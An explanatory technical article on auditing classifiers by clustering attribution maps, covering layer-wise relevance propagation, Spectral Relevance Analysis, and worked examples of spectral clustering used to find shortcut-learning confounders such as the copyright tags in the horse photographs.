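# Clustering the explanations of individual predictions to find systematic model errors

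## Why explaining single predictions misses recurring errors

Clustering explanations helps an auditor find faults that a machine-learning model repeats across a dataset. The auditor computes an explanation for each of many predictions, groups similar explanations, and asks an expert to judge the groups. Accuracy figures tend to hide recurring faults, and an auditor who reads only a handful of explanations can easily miss them.

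Each explanation is an attribution, a set of scores that measure how much each part of an input contributed to one prediction. The parts are usually words in a text or pixels in an image. The scores for an image, arranged in its shape, form an attribution map, which software usually displays as a heatmap. Several methods produce attributions, and much of the work on clustering uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the model's output backwards through its layers to the pixels.

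*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which proposed the attribution method LIME, describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of the test messages right. The attribution for one message gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

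"Posting" is a confounder here, meaning a feature that correlates with the label in the data but does not define it. A watermark can be a confounder, and so can the marker for left or right on a chest X-ray, which influenced the COVID-19 detectors examined in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) point out in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that whether a feature counts as a confounder often depends on what experts in the field expect of the model. For instance, the size of an ovarian follicle correlates with its maturity, but it takes some expertise to know that the valid criterion is the layering of its cells.

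A model shows Clever Hans behaviour when it gets answers right by relying on a confounder, which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) equates with taking a "shortcut". Hans was a Berlin horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst showed that the horse was reacting to a slight jerk of the questioner's head. It answered 89% of questions correctly when it could see the questioner and 6% when large blinders blocked its view.

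A systematic error is a fault that recurs across many inputs because the model relies on the same wrong cue. The model's predictions may all be right on the data at hand, but the fault produces wrong answers once the cue is missing or appears with another class.

### Why test accuracy does not expose the fault

Developers usually train a model and measure its accuracy on separate parts of the same dataset. If a confounder correlates with the label in one part, it also does in the other, so relying on it raises accuracy on both.

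In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. One was a neural network, and the other was an older type of classifier built on Fisher vectors, which summarise local image features statistically. For horses, the two had almost the same average precision (a measure of how well a classifier ranks the true examples above the rest): 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier. But their attribution maps showed that the network relied on horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier relied heavily on a source tag, a small copyright mark at the bottom of about a fifth of the horse photographs. The tags had gone unnoticed for almost a decade.

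A stronger confounder can create a very large gap between apparent and real performance. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained a network to recognise breast cancer metastases in microscope images from two hospitals, whose images differ in colour. In one version of the data, 98% of the healthy samples came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous ones from the other. The researchers chose the network's final state using validation images with the same proportions. A rule that used only colour would score 98% on such images, but 50% on a set with equal numbers of all four combinations of hospital and diagnosis. The network scored 99.0% on the validation images, but 55.3% on a balanced test set and 9.2% on the worst of the four combinations.

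The validation set did contain slight evidence of the problem. Only four of its 200 images broke the link between hospital and diagnosis, two in each direction. The network misclassified two images, and its accuracies for each combination of hospital and diagnosis imply that these were the two exceptions in one direction. But two mistakes in 200 look like ordinary noise to anyone who doesn't already suspect that the network relies on the hospital.

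Data from another source are a better check. *Why Should I Trust You?* describes a second newsgroup classifier, trained after its developers had removed many of the misleading words. Its accuracy was lower than the first classifier's on the original test messages (88.6% against 94.0%) but higher on a new collection of religious and atheist web pages (69.0% against 57.3%), so a developer choosing by test accuracy would have picked the wrong one. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* reports a chest X-ray model whose AUROC (a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.85 on its own data to 0.73 on an external dataset. However, suitable outside data are often hard to get, and a drop in the score does not identify the cue that caused it.

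### What a reader of single explanations misses

Sometimes a single attribution is enough to identify the cue. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that, in the extreme case, explaining one test image can expose the horse classifier's reliance on the copyright tag, but someone has to examine the right image. Reading a few chosen cases is still common. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of harmful-content detection, computes word-level attributions for representative examples of correct detections, false alarms and misses to look for recurring failures.

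A small sample may not contain the pattern at all. If a share *p* of the images has the pattern, the chance that *n* randomly drawn images all lack it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a pattern in 1% of the images and a sample of 50, this chance is about 60%.

| Share of images with the pattern | Chance that 50 random images show none | Images needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.01% | 14 |
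| 5% | 8% | 59 |
| 1% | 60% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |

The horse tag belongs in the top row, which is why reading maps by hand could find it. These figures are for one class. For a dataset with 1,000 classes, a reader would need about 300,000 readings to be equally sure of finding patterns that occur in 1% of each class. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the reader recognises the pattern whenever it appears. Anders and colleagues note that success depends on the examiner's perception and knowledge of the field. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected maps from all 20 classes without noticing that their neural network used the artificial padding around aeroplane pictures.

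With the same 1% pattern and 50 images, an auditor has about a 31% chance of seeing the pattern exactly once and only a 9% chance of seeing it twice or more. A single odd map is equally consistent with a recurring fault and a quirk of that one image, and the auditor can't tell which from the map alone. In the newsgroup example, the decisive figures, 22% and 99%, came from counting the word "Posting" in the training data, which is easy because text is searchable. Images contain no such string to search for, so the auditor has to compare the odd map with the others.

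Delzer and Bender observe that some explanations look valid simply because the input does not contain the confounder. Four fifths of the horse photographs had no source tag, and in some of them the Fisher vector classifier did respond to horse and rider. Someone who saw only the maps for those photographs would have found nothing wrong. Evidence from valid-looking maps accumulates slowly. Fifty in a row rule out, with 95% confidence, only patterns that affect more than about 6% of the images.

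One way to improve the odds is to stop drawing at random. *Why Should I Trust You?* treats the reader's patience as a budget of *B* explanations and selects them by a rule. Let *W*ᵢⱼ be the size of the weight that explanation *i* gives to word *j*. The importance of the word is then

*I*ⱼ = √(Σᵢ *W*ᵢⱼ),

and the rule looks for the *B* explanations whose words have the greatest total importance, counting each word once however often it occurs. An explanation that repeats words already covered therefore adds nothing. Finding the best set is computationally hard, but a program that adds the most useful explanation at each step is sure to reach at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best possible total. The paper tested this on people recruited online who knew something about religion and were no experts in machine learning. Each saw explanations of up to six messages and had to pick the better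 of the two newsgroup classifiers. Most succeeded even with a random selection, and the rule raised their success rate considerably.

So a few well-chosen explanations can be quite useful, at least when the confounder is common and the reader has a better model to compare. The rule is harder to apply to images because it needs features that mean the same thing in every input, and a patch of one photograph has no fixed counterpart in the next. The paper leaves that problem to future work. The rule also favours frequent cues. Other things being equal, a word that matters in 1% of the explanations has a tenth of the importance of a word that matters in all of them. The reader also still sees only single cases, with no count of how many others resemble each one.

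### Averages and global methods

Single maps are too narrow to reveal recurring errors, but averaging all the maps of a class can hide the different features a model relies on. Lapuschkin and colleagues show this with photographs of ships. Their neural network relied on the wheelhouse in some photographs and on the sails or the bow in others, so the individual maps look very different. The average of all the maps marks the centre of the image, which shows roughly where ships appear in photographs but almost nothing about how the network recognises them.

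An average map adds up the scores at each pixel position and divides by the number of images. Suppose a cue appears in a share *p* of the images, always at the same position and with the same score *s*. It contributes *p* × *s* to the average at that position, so a cue in 1% of the images contributes only a hundredth of its score. If the cue instead appears equally often at each of *m* positions, it contributes only *p* × *s*/*m* to each. Positive and negative scores at the same position can also cancel out.

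Averaging the maps can reveal a cue that often appears in the same area. The Fisher vector classifier's average horse map is bright along the bottom and in the bottom left corner, because the tag is often there. The average boat map is also bright at the bottom, where the water is. Even in these cases, the average does not show which photographs are affected, or whether a bright region reflects one cue in many images or several overlapping cues. A confounder whose position varied from image to image would produce a central blur much like the one produced by ships.

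Attribution methods are local, meaning that they explain one prediction at a time. Global methods describe the model's behaviour in general. One well-known global method uses concept activation vectors. A researcher collects images that contain some concept, such as stripes, and others that do not, then fits a linear boundary between the model's internal activations for the two sets. The direction perpendicular to the boundary represents stripes, and the researcher measures how strongly the model's output changes along it. This shows how sensitive the model is to stripes without anyone reading heatmaps, but someone has to think of stripes first. Anders and colleagues object that such methods measure the effect of features the investigator already knows or expects.

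Confounders are often things that nobody would anticipate. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* describes networks that could tell a hospital's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays with 100% accuracy. The two departments had different rates of pneumonia, so the department was a potential confounder for a pneumonia detector. The departments also used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images had inverted colours and distinctive text. The researchers noticed this only after going through the images by hand.

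Some global methods need no list of concepts and instead synthesise an input that maximises a neuron's activation or a class score. This input gives an idea of what the model treats as typical of a class. If a synthetic image had a tag in the corner, an expert would suspect that the model relies on the tag. To correct the data, the expert would also need to know how many real photographs the model classifies by the tag, and which ones, but the image does not show this.

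Clustering keeps the detail of local explanations and spreads the reading over the whole dataset, with no need to name the confounder in advance. Lapuschkin and colleagues called their version Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), and later researchers extended it. The whole procedure has seven steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every input under study.
2. Compare the attributions with one another in a common format.
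3. Group the similar ones.
4. Choose the classes and groups that deserve inspection.
5. Judge, with an expert, what the members of each chosen group share.
6. Transfer the verdict to every member of the group.
7. Test whether the suspected feature really drives the predictions.

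## Making attributions comparable across a dataset

Clustering compares attributions number by number, so the auditor first has to choose an attribution method and convert its output to a format in which each position means the same thing for every prediction. These choices largely determine which errors can form a cluster. Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP as the attribution method for SpRAy.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

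A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of neurons in the layer below by learned weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function to produce its activation. Each product is the contribution of one lower neuron to the neuron above.

LRP goes through the layers in the opposite direction. It starts with the network's score for a class, treats this number as the relevance of the output neuron, and distributes it among the neurons below in proportion to their contributions. If *z*ᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron *i* to neuron *j* in the next layer up, the relevance of neuron *i* is

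*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) *R*ⱼ.

Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 10, and three neurons below it contributed 3, 1 and 1. The contributions add up to 5, so the neuron that contributed 3 receives three fifths of the relevance, which is 6, and the other two receive 2 each. A lower neuron usually feeds several neurons above it, and its relevance is the total of the shares it receives from them. If the neuron that received 6 also receives 1.5 from other neurons above it, it has 7.5 to pass on to the layer below, and the procedure continues in this way until it reaches the pixels.

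The shares of 6, 2 and 2 add up to the original 10. The same holds at every neuron, so the total stays the same from layer to layer, and the pixel scores add up to the class score:

Σₚ *R*ₚ = *f*(*x*).

This property, called conservation, lets the auditor add up the relevance of any region in a map and treat the total as that region's share of the class score. For example, pixels with a combined relevance of 2 account for a tenth of a class score of 20.

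Negative contributions complicate matters. Suppose the three contributions are 6, 1 and −2, which again add up to 5. LRP has several rules for this case, and they give quite different shares of the same relevance of 10:

| Rule | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional shares, as above | 12 | 2 | −4 |
| Positive contributions only | 8.6 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Positive part counted twice, negative part once with a minus sign | 17.1 | 2.9 | −10 |

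Every row adds up to 10. Lapuschkin and colleagues used the last rule for their neural network on the PASCAL VOC photographs and the second rule for most layers of networks that play Atari games.

The proportional rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 3, 1 and −3.9 add up to only 0.1, so a relevance of 10 is split into shares of 300, 100 and −390. A common remedy is to move the denominator away from zero by a small constant. With a constant of 0.4, the shares shrink to 60, 20 and −78, but they add up to 2 instead of 10. Conservation is then only approximate, and in extreme cases like this one most of the relevance is lost.

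Anders and colleagues use three LRP rules in one network, for the layers near the output, in the middle and near the input. Any such combination works as long as it is the same for every image. Maps from different kinds of model are harder to compare. The Fisher vector classifier, for instance, has no weighted connections between single pixels and its image features, so LRP spreads the relevance of each feature evenly over the patch it came from. This makes its maps visibly coarser than the neural network's, regardless of what the two models rely on.

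### Other attribution methods

Gradient-based sensitivity analysis measures how much the class score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Lapuschkin and colleagues object that this describes the model's local behaviour and does not explain the score it gave. The difference can determine whether clustering works. For example, a linear model might add 4 to its horse score if a photograph has a source tag and 1 if it shows a horse. The gradient is (4, 1) for every photograph, so clustering the gradients cannot separate tagged photographs from untagged ones. The contributions to the score are (4, 1) for a tagged horse and (0, 1) for an untagged one, which separates the two groups. Gradients in a deep network do vary between images, but they still measure how sensitive the score is to each pixel, not how much the pixel contributed to it.

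Grad-CAM combines the activations of a late layer, weighted by their average gradients, and keeps only the positive part, which discards evidence against the class. The map is often 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells. This low resolution makes it stable and easy to compare, but a small watermark may blur into its surroundings.

Shapley attributions, which come from game theory, measure how much adding a feature changes the output on average, over all the orders in which the features could be added. They add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, much as LRP scores add up to the output. The number of feature combinations doubles with each feature, so software has to estimate the values from a sample. Sampling noise can make two maps differ even though the model relied on the same thing in both images.

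Delzer and Bender found that the look of a method's heatmaps is a poor guide to choosing a method. On their face photographs, clear and readable heatmaps did not necessarily lead to usable clusters, while on a synthetic dataset rather ugly ones often worked very well. They suggest that heatmaps cluster well when their patterns are consistent within a group and distinct between groups. They observed this while trying several settings and did not run a controlled comparison, but it makes sense, because a distortion that affects all the maps of a group in the same way does not harm the grouping.

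### Preparing the maps

The auditor must first decide which output to explain. A classifier with 20 classes produces 20 scores, and each score has a different attribution map for the same photograph. If the auditor mixes maps for different classes, the clusters tend to reproduce the classes. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by clustering only the melanoma images of a skin-lesion dataset, so that the clusters could show different ways of recognising melanoma.

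Anders and colleagues also work class by class and explain the score of the true label, even where the model gave another class a higher score. The map of a misclassified image then shows the evidence for and against the correct class, but it may not show what led the model to predict the wrong one. For example, if a horse tag appears on a photograph of a car, the map for "horse" will highlight the tag, but the map for "car" might not. An auditor mainly interested in errors may therefore want to explain the predicted class as well.

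A digital photograph stores a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, and LRP assigns a separate relevance to each of the three. Auditors usually add these up, which leaves one number per pixel and preserves the total but discards any information about colour. If a pixel in a red digit has relevances of 6, 0 and 0, and a pixel in a white digit has 2, 2 and 2, both add up to 6, and the two maps may be indistinguishable. Anders and colleagues therefore kept the channels separate in an experiment with handwritten digits in which colour was the planted confounder. This triples the length of each image's list of relevances, and the auditor must either suspect colour beforehand or run the analysis both ways.

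The maps must also have the same shape. The Fisher vector classifier accepts photographs of any proportions, so its raw maps have different numbers of pixels. Lapuschkin and colleagues laid a grid of 20 by 20 cells over each map and added up the relevance in each cell, which gave 400 numbers per map. In a photograph of 480 by 360 pixels, a cell covers 24 by 18 pixels. Because the cells contain sums, the 400 numbers have the same total as the original map.

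Pooling makes the later computations faster and the comparison less sensitive to small shifts. If a tag shifts by five pixels, most of it stays in the same cell, whereas a pixel-by-pixel comparison would show a large difference. However, a cell in which relevances of +5 and −5 cancel out looks exactly like an empty cell. A grid that is too coarse can also merge a small cue with the object next to it. Lapuschkin and colleagues obtained similar results with grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 cells. This is reassuring, but the tag they studied produces strong relevance near the edge of the picture, and a weaker cue close to the horse might be lost in a 5 by 5 grid.

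Fitting every photograph to a square grid also squeezes landscape and portrait pictures in different directions. This distortion may have contributed to the horse analysis putting tags on landscape and portrait photographs in separate clusters. Padding the pictures to a square keeps their proportions but adds empty borders, whose position still depends on the picture's original orientation.

The last step is to normalise the maps, because conservation makes their values grow with the class score. Suppose two photographs have the same pattern of relevance but scores of 5 and 20. Every value in the second map is four times as large, and the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between the maps is three times the length of the first, although the model relied on the same parts of both pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues divided each of their heatmaps of Atari games by its largest absolute value. This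 is simple, but a single extreme pixel can push all the other values close to zero. Pahde and colleagues instead use the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two maps when they are treated as vectors. It is zero for the two photographs.

Normalisation loses information. A faint, noisy map from a low-confidence prediction counts as much as the map from a confident one, so the auditor may have to check the prediction scores of a cluster's members separately.

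### Cues that move

After these steps, the distance between two maps depends on how much relevance each has in the same cells. This works well for cues with a fixed position, such as source tags in a bottom corner, padding along the borders, and the black circle that a microscope leaves around a skin lesion. Each of these cues puts relevance in the same few cells of many images, so the maps of those images are close together.

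Comparing maps cell by cell can fail to group images that share a cue if the cue's position varies. Suppose three normalised maps each have all their relevance in a single cell, which contains a tag at the bottom left in the first, the same tag at the top right in the second, and a horse in the centre in the third. The Euclidean distance is √2 for every pair and the cosine distance is 1, so the two tagged photographs are as different from each other as they are from the photograph of the horse. If 100 images contain the tag, spread evenly over 20 cells, the auditor can at best expect 20 groups of five, which are easy to overlook in a large dataset.

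Clustering can also make the opposite mistake and group explanations that rely on different features, because an input map records where the relevance lies and how much there is, but not what the model responded to. For example, a caption along the bottom edge of an image can produce nearly the same map as a strip of grass there.

Pahde and colleagues show the problem with moving cues in their skin-lesion data. Some images contain a ruler that the doctor placed beside the lesion, and the researchers added an artificial black microscope circle to others. They computed LRP maps for a 50-layer network, summed the colour channels and clustered the maps by cosine distance. The images with circles formed a cluster, but those with rulers were scattered across the plot of input maps. The ruler images did form a clear group when the researchers used relevance from inside the network. They conclude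 that the ruler is too complex a cue for input space. Its varying position is probably a large part of the reason. The researchers compared the two plots by eye and did not measure how many rulers each clustering recovered.

### Attributions at hidden layers

LRP works backward through every layer to reach the pixels, so it also produces relevance scores for the hidden layers, those between input and output, without extra computation. In a typical image network, a hidden layer consists of channels. Each channel responds to one kind of pattern wherever it appears in the image, and the channel's relevance scores form a small grid that shows where that pattern affected the class score.

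To remove information about position, Pahde and colleagues kept only the largest relevance in each channel's grid. They used the output of the third of their network's four main blocks. At the usual image size of 224 by 224 pixels, this output has 1,024 channels with 14 by 14 positions each, so taking the maximum reduces about 200,000 numbers to 1,024. If a channel responds to ruler markings, it gets a high number whether the ruler is to the left of the lesion or below it, so the two images get more similar representations.

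Taking the average of each grid would also remove the position, but it gives low scores to cues that cover only a small area. A cue with a relevance of 5 at four of the 196 positions and zero elsewhere has an average of about 0.1, the same as a faint background with 0.1 everywhere. The maximum distinguishes the two, at 5 and 0.1, but it ignores how much of the image a pattern covers and hides negative relevance in any channel that has a positive score somewhere. Anders and colleagues kept the full grids, so position still affects the comparison, although more coarsely than in the original image.

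Hidden layers also help separate cues that overlap in the image. In the breast cancer images of Delzer and Bender, the hospital's colour cast covers the same pixels as the cells that a pathologist would examine, so an input map that highlights the tissue could reflect either cue. If the network represents colour and cell structure in different channels, the channel relevances will differ between predictions based on colour and those based on cell structure, even when the highlighted pixels are the same.

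This depends on how closely neurons and concepts match one to one. Pahde and colleagues point out that several neurons may represent the same thing, and that one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The first problem spreads a cue's relevance over many scores, and the second can give two images similar scores for different reasons. An expert also can't read a list of 1,024 channel scores like a heatmap, so they have to judge the cluster from its images and their input maps.

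### Relevance through single channels

Concept relevance propagation (CRP), an extension of LRP, connects hidden channels back to the pixels. It runs LRP from the output to a chosen layer, sets the relevance of all but the selected channels to zero, and propagates the remaining relevance to the input. The resulting heatmap shows the part of the class score that passed through those channels. In Delzer and Bender's example of a network that recognises smiling faces, one heatmap could show the relevance of the mouth and another the relevance of a watermark.

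For a given image, each share of relevance is proportional to the relevance above it, so the maps for all the channels of a layer add up to the ordinary LRP map. For example, the same patch of tissue might have a relevance of 6 in two images, with 5 coming through a colour channel and 1 through a channel for cell structure in the first image, and the reverse in the second. The ordinary maps would agree at this patch, but the channel maps would show that the model relied mostly on colour in the first image and on cell structure in the second.

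The auditor still has to choose which channels to look at, because a layer of 512 channels and a set of 800 images would give 409,600 heatmaps, too many to read. It is more practical to cluster the channel relevances first and then compute maps for the few channels that are prominent in a suspicious group. When several channels share a cue, Pahde and colleagues condition the map on a combination of them, a direction like the one for stripes in the concept method described earlier. To find that direction, they need some images already known to contain the cue, so this helps more with locating a known confounder than with discovering a new one.

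### Choosing a layer

Delzer and Bender found that the best layer from which to cluster relevance depends on the confounder. Later layers of a network tend to represent more complex features that are closer to human concepts, such as objects and their parts, while earlier ones respond to edges, colours and brightness.

Their synthetic dataset, Squares, contains 64-by-64-pixel images of a small red square at a random position. The class depends on whether the square is dark or bright. The confounder is background brightness, which matches the class in 98% of the images. The researchers trained an 18-layer network on these data, computed attributions for the bright-square class, and compared the clusterings from layer 6, in the middle of the network, and layer 12, the second to last in their numbering. With layer 6, images with bright and dark backgrounds formed two separate groups. With layer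 12, the larger group split into more fragments, and the arrangement of the images followed background brightness less closely.

Brightness is a very simple visual feature, so the network plausibly represents it more distinctly in its middle layers than in those near the end. The size of the difference is uncertain because the comparison relies on two-dimensional t-SNE plots, which do not preserve distances faithfully, and includes no numerical score.

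On the harder datasets, clustering usually worked best at the last layers. This was true of the follicle images, where the confounder is size, of one version of the breast cancer images, and of face photographs with a watermark of varying opacity. Every face photograph has the watermark in the bottom right corner, so position can't distinguish the images, and only the model's response to a bold or faint mark can. The researchers began their search at the second-to-last layer, which may also have favoured the later layers somewhat. On ImageNet, too, the layer with the sharpest clusters varied from class to class.

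The choice of layer affected Delzer and Bender's SpRAy results more than any other setting, and finding a good layer took considerable trial and error. Computing the relevance for several layers takes little compute, since a single backward pass produces all of it, but someone has to examine each clustering. Delzer and Bender knew the confounder, so they could see which layer brought it out. But an auditor looking for an unknown confounder may see fragments at one layer and two neat groups at another without knowing which clustering reflects the fault.

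## Grouping the attributions

Once the attributions are lists of numbers in the same format, the auditor can look for groups of similar lists. SpRAy does this with spectral clustering, which links each attribution map to the maps most similar to it, then finds parts of the network with few links to the rest. Lapuschkin and colleagues give no specific reason for choosing it over simpler algorithms, but Delzer and Bender suggest that one reason may be the shape of the groups. The k-means algorithm, which assigns each point to the nearest of *k* centres, works best on compact, rounded groups, while spectral clustering can also find long or curved ones. For example, if a watermark fades gradually from bold to faint across a set of photographs, the maps may form a long chain. K-means would tend to cut this chain into pieces, but spectral clustering can keep it together because the links between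 neighbours run along its whole length.

### The algorithm on six maps

Suppose an auditor has relevance maps for six horse photographs and reduces each map to two numbers, the share of relevance on the horse and the share on a tag in the corner.

| Map | Share on the horse | Share on the tag | Two nearest maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2, 3 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 1, 3 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1, 2 |
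| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5, 6 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 4, 6 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 4, 5 |

The auditor first chooses a number of neighbours *k*, here 2, and sets *a*ᵢⱼ to 1 if map *j* is among the *k* maps nearest to map *i*, and to 0 otherwise. This relation can be one-sided. An unusual map has nearest neighbours like any other, but it may not be among the nearest neighbours of any other map. The next step therefore makes the matrix symmetric. Lapuschkin and colleagues use the maximum,

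*w*ᵢⱼ = max(*a*ᵢⱼ, *a*ⱼᵢ),

so two maps have a link if at least one of them has the other as a neighbour. Anders, Marinč and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing ImageNet with Spectral Relevance Analysis*, use the average of *a*ᵢⱼ and *a*ⱼᵢ instead, which gives one-sided links half the weight of mutual ones. In the example every link is mutual, so both rules give the same affinity matrix *W*. It has a 1 for every pair within a triple and a 0 everywhere else. Drawn as a network, it consists of two separate triangles.

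The degree of a map is the total weight of its links, *d*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ, which is 2 for all six maps. With the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix *D*, the graph Laplacian is

*L* = *D* − *W*.

This matrix is useful because of what happens when the auditor assigns a number *f*ᵢ to every map. Von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, shows that

*f*ᵀ*Lf* = ½ Σᵢⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ (*f*ᵢ − *f*ⱼ)².

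The result is small when linked maps have similar numbers, and it is zero only when all linked maps have the same number. SpRAy uses a normalised Laplacian, which divides each entry of *L* by √(*d*ᵢ*d*ⱼ). This reduces the influence of maps with many links, and Lapuschkin and colleagues note that it also makes results comparable across classes of different sizes. In the example, the normalised matrix has 1 on the diagonal, −½ for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere.

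The algorithm then computes the eigenvectors of this matrix. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The list (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) is one of them. For map 1 the matrix gives 1 − ½ − ½ = 0, and likewise for the other maps, so the eigenvalue is 0. The same is true of (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1). For the list (1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0), the matrix gives 1 + ½ = 1.5 for map 1, −1.5 for map 2 and 0 for the rest, so its eigenvalue is 1.5. The full set of eigenvalues is

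0, 0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5.

Von Luxburg proves that the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate pieces in the graph. The two zeros therefore indicate two clusters.

To assign the maps to clusters, the algorithm puts the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues side by side as columns. Each row contains the new coordinates of one map, and the rows form the spectral embedding. When both eigenvectors are scaled to length 1, maps 1 to 3 all lie at (0.58, 0) and maps 4 to 6 all lie at (0, 0.58). The small differences within each triple have disappeared, and k-means or almost any other clustering algorithm will find the two groups.

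### When one link joins the triangles

Real attribution maps seldom fall into completely separate pieces. Suppose that map 3 has 60% of its relevance on the horse and 40% on the tag, and map 4 has the reverse. The two nearest neighbours of map 3 are now maps 4 and 2. Map 3 is still a neighbour of map 1, so the maximum rule preserves both triangles and adds a single link between maps 3 and 4. The eigenvalues become

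0, 0.20, 1.17, 1.5, 1.5, 1.63.

Only one eigenvalue is now zero, because the graph is in one piece, but the second is still small. This second eigenvalue is the smallest value that the ratio *f*ᵀ*Lf* / Σ*d*ᵢ*f*ᵢ² can take for lists *f* whose degree-weighted sum is zero. If the maps of one triangle get +1 and those of the other −1, only the joining link contributes to the numerator, which is (1 + 1)² = 4. The denominator is 14, so the ratio is 0.29. Moving the values for maps 3 and 4 closer to zero lowers the ratio to its minimum of 0.20.

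The second eigenvector of the normalised matrix is (0.45, 0.45, 0.32, −0.32, −0.45, −0.45). Its signs separate the original triples. *Measuring the stability of spectral clustering* (2019) notes that splitting a graph by the signs of its second eigenvector is common practice. In the two-dimensional embedding, map 3 is 0.15 from maps 1 and 2 and 0.64 from map 4. Before the embedding, it was closer to map 4 (0.28) than to map 2 (0.35). Spectral clustering keeps map 3 with maps 1 and 2 because map 3 is linked to both of them and has only one link to the other triangle.

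The averaging rule makes almost no difference here. It halves the weight of two one-sided links, and the second eigenvalue rises from 0.20 to 0.21. Weighting the links by similarity can matter more. Delzer and Bender describe a version of SpRAy in which the link between neighbouring maps *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ has the weight

exp(−‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

where σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. With σ = 1, all the weights in the example are between 0.91 and 1, and the two triples remain. With σ = 0.1, the link between maps 3 and 4 has a weight of only 0.018, but this is still about nine times the weight of the link between maps 2 and 3. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0.001, 0.10, 1.90, 2.00 and 2.00, which indicates three clusters of two maps each: mostly horse, mixed, and mostly tag. Both answers are reasonable descriptions of the six maps. On the PASCAL VOC photographs, Lapuschkin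 and colleagues got very similar results with simple links and with links based on distance.

### Reading the eigengap

When no eigenvalue except the first is exactly zero, the auditor looks for an eigengap, a jump between successive eigenvalues. In the joined example, the gap between the second and third eigenvalues is 0.96, and no other gap exceeds 0.33, so the best guess is still two clusters.

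A large gap also makes the embedding more reliable. Von Luxburg explains this with a theorem by Davis and Kahan. If noise changes the Laplacian by a matrix *H*, the space spanned by the leading eigenvectors can rotate by only a limited amount, whose sine is at most

‖*H*‖ / δ,

where δ is roughly the size of the eigengap. When the gap is wide, a few stray links between clusters barely move the coordinates. When it is narrow, the limit becomes too loose to guarantee anything.

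Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate the weakness of the eigengap by repeating one of von Luxburg's simulations. They drew points from four bell curves centred at 2, 4, 6 and 8. With a standard deviation of 0.2, there were four zero eigenvalues and an obvious gap. With 0.4, those four eigenvalues were no longer all zero, but the gap still indicated four groups. With 0.8, there was no clear gap. Even then, assigning each point to the nearest centre would match about 84% of the points to the right curve. The lack of an eigengap therefore does not mean that all the maps are alike, since the groups may overlap.

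For the horse photographs, the eigenvalues of the Fisher vector classifier's maps had visible gaps after the third and fourth. Lapuschkin and colleagues identified four clusters: horse and rider, tags on portrait photographs, tags on landscape photographs, and hurdles with other riding equipment. The two tag clusters were well separated from the main group, while the hurdles were closer to it, which may be why there was a gap after the third eigenvalue as well as the fourth. For the neural network's maps and for the photographs, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single cluster. The tag clusters therefore came from the Fisher vector classifier's behaviour and were not obvious from the photographs' similarity.

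A model can be flawed even if its maps form a single cluster. If every photograph in a class had the same tag and the model always relied on it, the maps would be very similar and form one cluster.

### The number of neighbours

Lapuschkin and colleagues set the number of neighbours to log(*n*), where *n* is the number of maps. Von Luxburg suggests this as a first approximation for very large graphs, based on theoretical results that hold only as *n* approaches infinity. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has up to 1,300 training photographs per class, so the rule gives at most 7.2, or 8 after rounding up. Anders and colleagues got the most consistent groups with 10 neighbours. Smaller numbers broke the graph into too many fragments, and larger ones had little or no effect.

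Fragments are a problem because spectral clustering treats every disconnected piece as a cluster. *Randomized Near Neighbor Graphs, Giant Components, and Applications in Data Science* (2017) gives an extreme example in which a nearest-neighbour graph of data with five clusters broke into about 700 pieces. The paper proposes linking each point to *k* points chosen at random from a larger set of near neighbours. This uses the same number of links, but they reach further, and the graph in the example then had the correct five pieces.

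Too many neighbours can hide a small cluster. If the auditor uses three neighbours for the original six maps, each map's neighbours have to include one from the other triple. The table shows how quickly the evidence for two clusters disappears.

| Graph of the six maps | Eigenvalues | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two neighbours | 0, 0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | after the second |
| Two neighbours, with one link joining the triangles | 0, 0.20, 1.17, 1.5, 1.5, 1.63 | after the second |
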